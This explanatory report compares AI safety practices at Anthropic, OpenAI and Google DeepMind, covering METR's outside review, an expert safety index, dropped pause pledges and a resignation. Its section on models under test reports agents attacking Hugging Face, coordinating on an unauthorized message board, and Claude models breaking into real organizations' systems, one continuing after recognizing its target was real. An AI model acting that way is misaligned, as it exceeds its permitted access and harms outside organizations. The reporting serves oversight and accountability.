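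In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff gave a similar average estimate, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, also called her own estimate very uncertain, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence that either is right.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions and show where they depended on redacted material, but could not reveal that material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

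The redactions make it especially hard to check METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic has a serious reason for them. If the methods do speed up research, publishing them could speed up every other company too. It would be better to give a government body the power to read the full version than to publish it, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena it.

Outside access was most valuable in revealing a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said that more than two was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than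 two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. That same week, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's threshold for research acceleration, though Cotra thought it already had.

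In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Anthropic reached the conclusion that METR's work pointed to, but did not concede that its current models had doubled the pace.

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI instead measures the tasks its agents complete. It estimates that in October they finished, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, and reported in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

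### When models under test reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated in August. They obtained more than 1,000 unredacted records of the agents' activity, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI tightened its monitoring, and it made its September pledge on outside access after these details became public.

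OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

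All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding between the two companies about the set-up, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. An outside tester can therefore add a risk as well as a check. METR had a separate security incident earlier in 2026, when attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

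Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, halting all its cyber tests on the first day and identifying the three incidents on the second. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic and Irregular had missed them for about three months, as had the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

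Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. This explanation fits some of the behavior better than the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it realized its target was real, which Anthropic found encouraging, though it warned against reading much into three isolated cases. TechFeed noted that by September Anthropic had acknowledged its models' motivated reasoning as an alignment problem.

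Anthropic resumed outside cyber testing with new safety controls, which it disclosed on 31 August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It had also promised more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its testing partners. On 9 September, METR committed to publishing at least one report on the incidents and the conditions under which it worked. METR says a full inquiry needs the models, complete records or a way to recreate the tests, interviews with staff, and tools for searching the training data. In July, Anthropic had offered the records and some use of the models, but had not mentioned interviews or training data.

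## How expert panels and critics rank the three companies

Most outsiders have far less access than METR and must judge the companies largely by what they publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on that public record in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's summer 2026 edition ranks nine companies, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third.

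### How the panel graded them

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. They drew on company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey, which all three answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise, weighing the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain results to get an overall score.

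| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

A C+ is worth 2.3 on this scale and a B- is worth 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, so the scorecard shows it down to a C since the winter 2025 edition, although the body of the report still gives it a C+. The difference between the two letters matters little. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they agreed on OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind or disagreed widely.

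Anthropic led every domain in the winter 2025 edition. This time OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and the panel credited it with more varied external testing. Another reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. Google DeepMind scored slightly lower because its model cards report results in less detail. All three got a C+, so OpenAI's lead is smaller than one grade step.

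Anthropic's first place overall comes more from subjects other than risk assessment, which counts for only a sixth of the overall score. Its widest lead over OpenAI, by letter grade, is in governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. The risk assessment grades are a better guide than the overall ranking to which company tests its models most thoroughly, and they are close to a tie.

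Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is weak evidence that its system cards are more complete than OpenAI's, because the grade also depends on other disclosures and on policy positions. Anthropic publishes both its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and a specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, and Google DeepMind publishes neither. Other indicators in this domain cover voluntary codes, incident reporting, answers to the institute's own survey and the companies' positions on safety laws. Reviewers found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to such laws than Anthropic. These are reasonable things to grade, but a company's lobbying record doesn't show whether it publishes its awkward test results.

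### What the grades can't show

Apart from some benchmark results and reported incidents, the index grades companies on the practices they disclose, not on how safe their models are. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies claim, so it assumes their official reports are true, and that it finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tested carefully but published little would probably score worse than one that tested carelessly but published a lot.

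Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI examine the risks of internal use earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had disclosed nothing comparable, got no such recommendation.

Later events showed the limits of grading companies on their documents. Seven weeks after the panel's evidence cutoff, OpenAI, which the panel had just ranked first for risk assessment, disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Reviewers also could not have marked Anthropic down for break-ins by its own models, because the company had not yet discovered them. The panel's criticism that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" is now dated, because METR staff have been working in Anthropic's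 offices since October.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised the separate concern that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. A strict panel would lower every company's grade but have less effect on their order. It might still favor companies whose leaders talk openly about extreme risk, since one indicator rewards this. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalizes developers of open models. That objection hardly affects the order of the top three, whose leading models are all closed.

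Other rankings provide only a limited check on the Future of Life Institute's. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety policies and updated its ratings in July 2026. But the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain, and its panel did only the scoring. If the two rankings agreed, the shared material would explain much of the agreement. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index would be a more independent check, because it measures how much developers disclose about their models in general. But the editions the institute cites are from 2023 and 2024, before any of the three companies' current safety policies.

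### The dispute over pausing

The panel's most serious criticism was that all three companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They said that Anthropic had replaced a pledge to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors; that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements if competitors did less; and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

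The institute wrote in its summary that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios attributed the view to the panel. In the detailed findings, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The panel still gave Anthropic's policy the best grade of the nine because it was the most detailed.

Under its old RSP, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, but wrote in their own names, set out the company's two main reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. First, if Anthropic paused while less careful rivals went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic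 an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said this incentive had created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He also argued that evidence about risk can stay ambiguous for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a company that paused on such evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, but he did not rule out a pause in other circumstances.

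Karnofsky's admission about pressure is the most valuable part of the defense, because critics of self-assessment have long suspected such pressure. It is a good reason to change a rule that punishes a company for its own honest findings. But Anthropic could have done that without removing the punishment, by giving the judgment to someone with no stake in the answer. It argued at the time that there were too few established organizations to make broader outside review feasible. Less than eight months later it invited METR in, so the obstacle can't have been as large as it looked.

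How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause, in a footnote. The original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still believed the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

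Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but came to see the change more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred candor to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the new Risk Reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals, although the goals aren't binding.

They still worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will cause less alarm than a pause would, and that other companies may copy the retreat without the extra transparency. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, when it could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on those goals. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed, without explanation, its references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under "active assessment".

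On balance their judgment was reasonable in March, but the loss looks larger now. The RSP's current research threshold comes from the highest research threshold in the old policy, and in November Anthropic said it had met the current one. The old rules would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready, pause, or invoke the escape clause, while the new ones require it to pursue its own roadmap goals and account for the risk in its reports.

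Anthropic also scrapped a lower research threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That same month, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed its research threshold. This timing is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic changes its thresholds as its models approach them, but it fits Karnofsky's account of bad incentives equally well.

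Two of the companies have nonetheless paused voluntarily. OpenAI did so in August, and Fortune reported in September that Anthropic had paused some of its training as well. Both pauses followed security incidents that were already public, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if the only reason to pause were a private test result.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers

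Critics of Google DeepMind's policy complain most about what it leaves out. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the new governance section "thin". Google states there that it has allocated responsibilities and set procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may consult outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't say when it would do so or what they would see. The reviewer concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

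The Future of Life Institute made much the same criticism and recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. Both criticisms rest on the published text, and Google may well have a clearer chain of command than it has described. If so, it could answer most of the criticism by publishing a page or two about it. OpenAI has already described its chain of command, so the panel could make a more specific recommendation, that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

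The reviewer thought version 3.1 was a meaningful improvement in other respects, including the new Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security standard that adds protection against insiders. Google also kept a single policy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate one to satisfy regulators. But the reviewer thought the line between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons was unclear, and wanted Google to publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

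### A resignation at OpenAI

The institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's launch safety reports, published an essay about safety culture in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He therefore produced many of the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI.

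Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the guardrails when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices". But he thought they were too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives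 had to come from outside the company.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. These changes are real, but OpenAI made many of them after the Hugging Face attack, so the reply does little to rebut Robinson's claim that the company improves its safeguards in response to failures.

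Robinson disclosed that he had hired a PR firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone. Some online commenters suggested that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should also disclose how much stock they hold. Knowing Robinson's holdings would help readers judge his motives, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI employs enough people with experience in safety-critical industries. More importantly, he describes only one company, so his essay can't show that OpenAI's culture is worse than its rivals'. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" when he quit.

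The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted ways with them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, objected that the company had not disclosed enough about the case, 爱范儿 reported. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.
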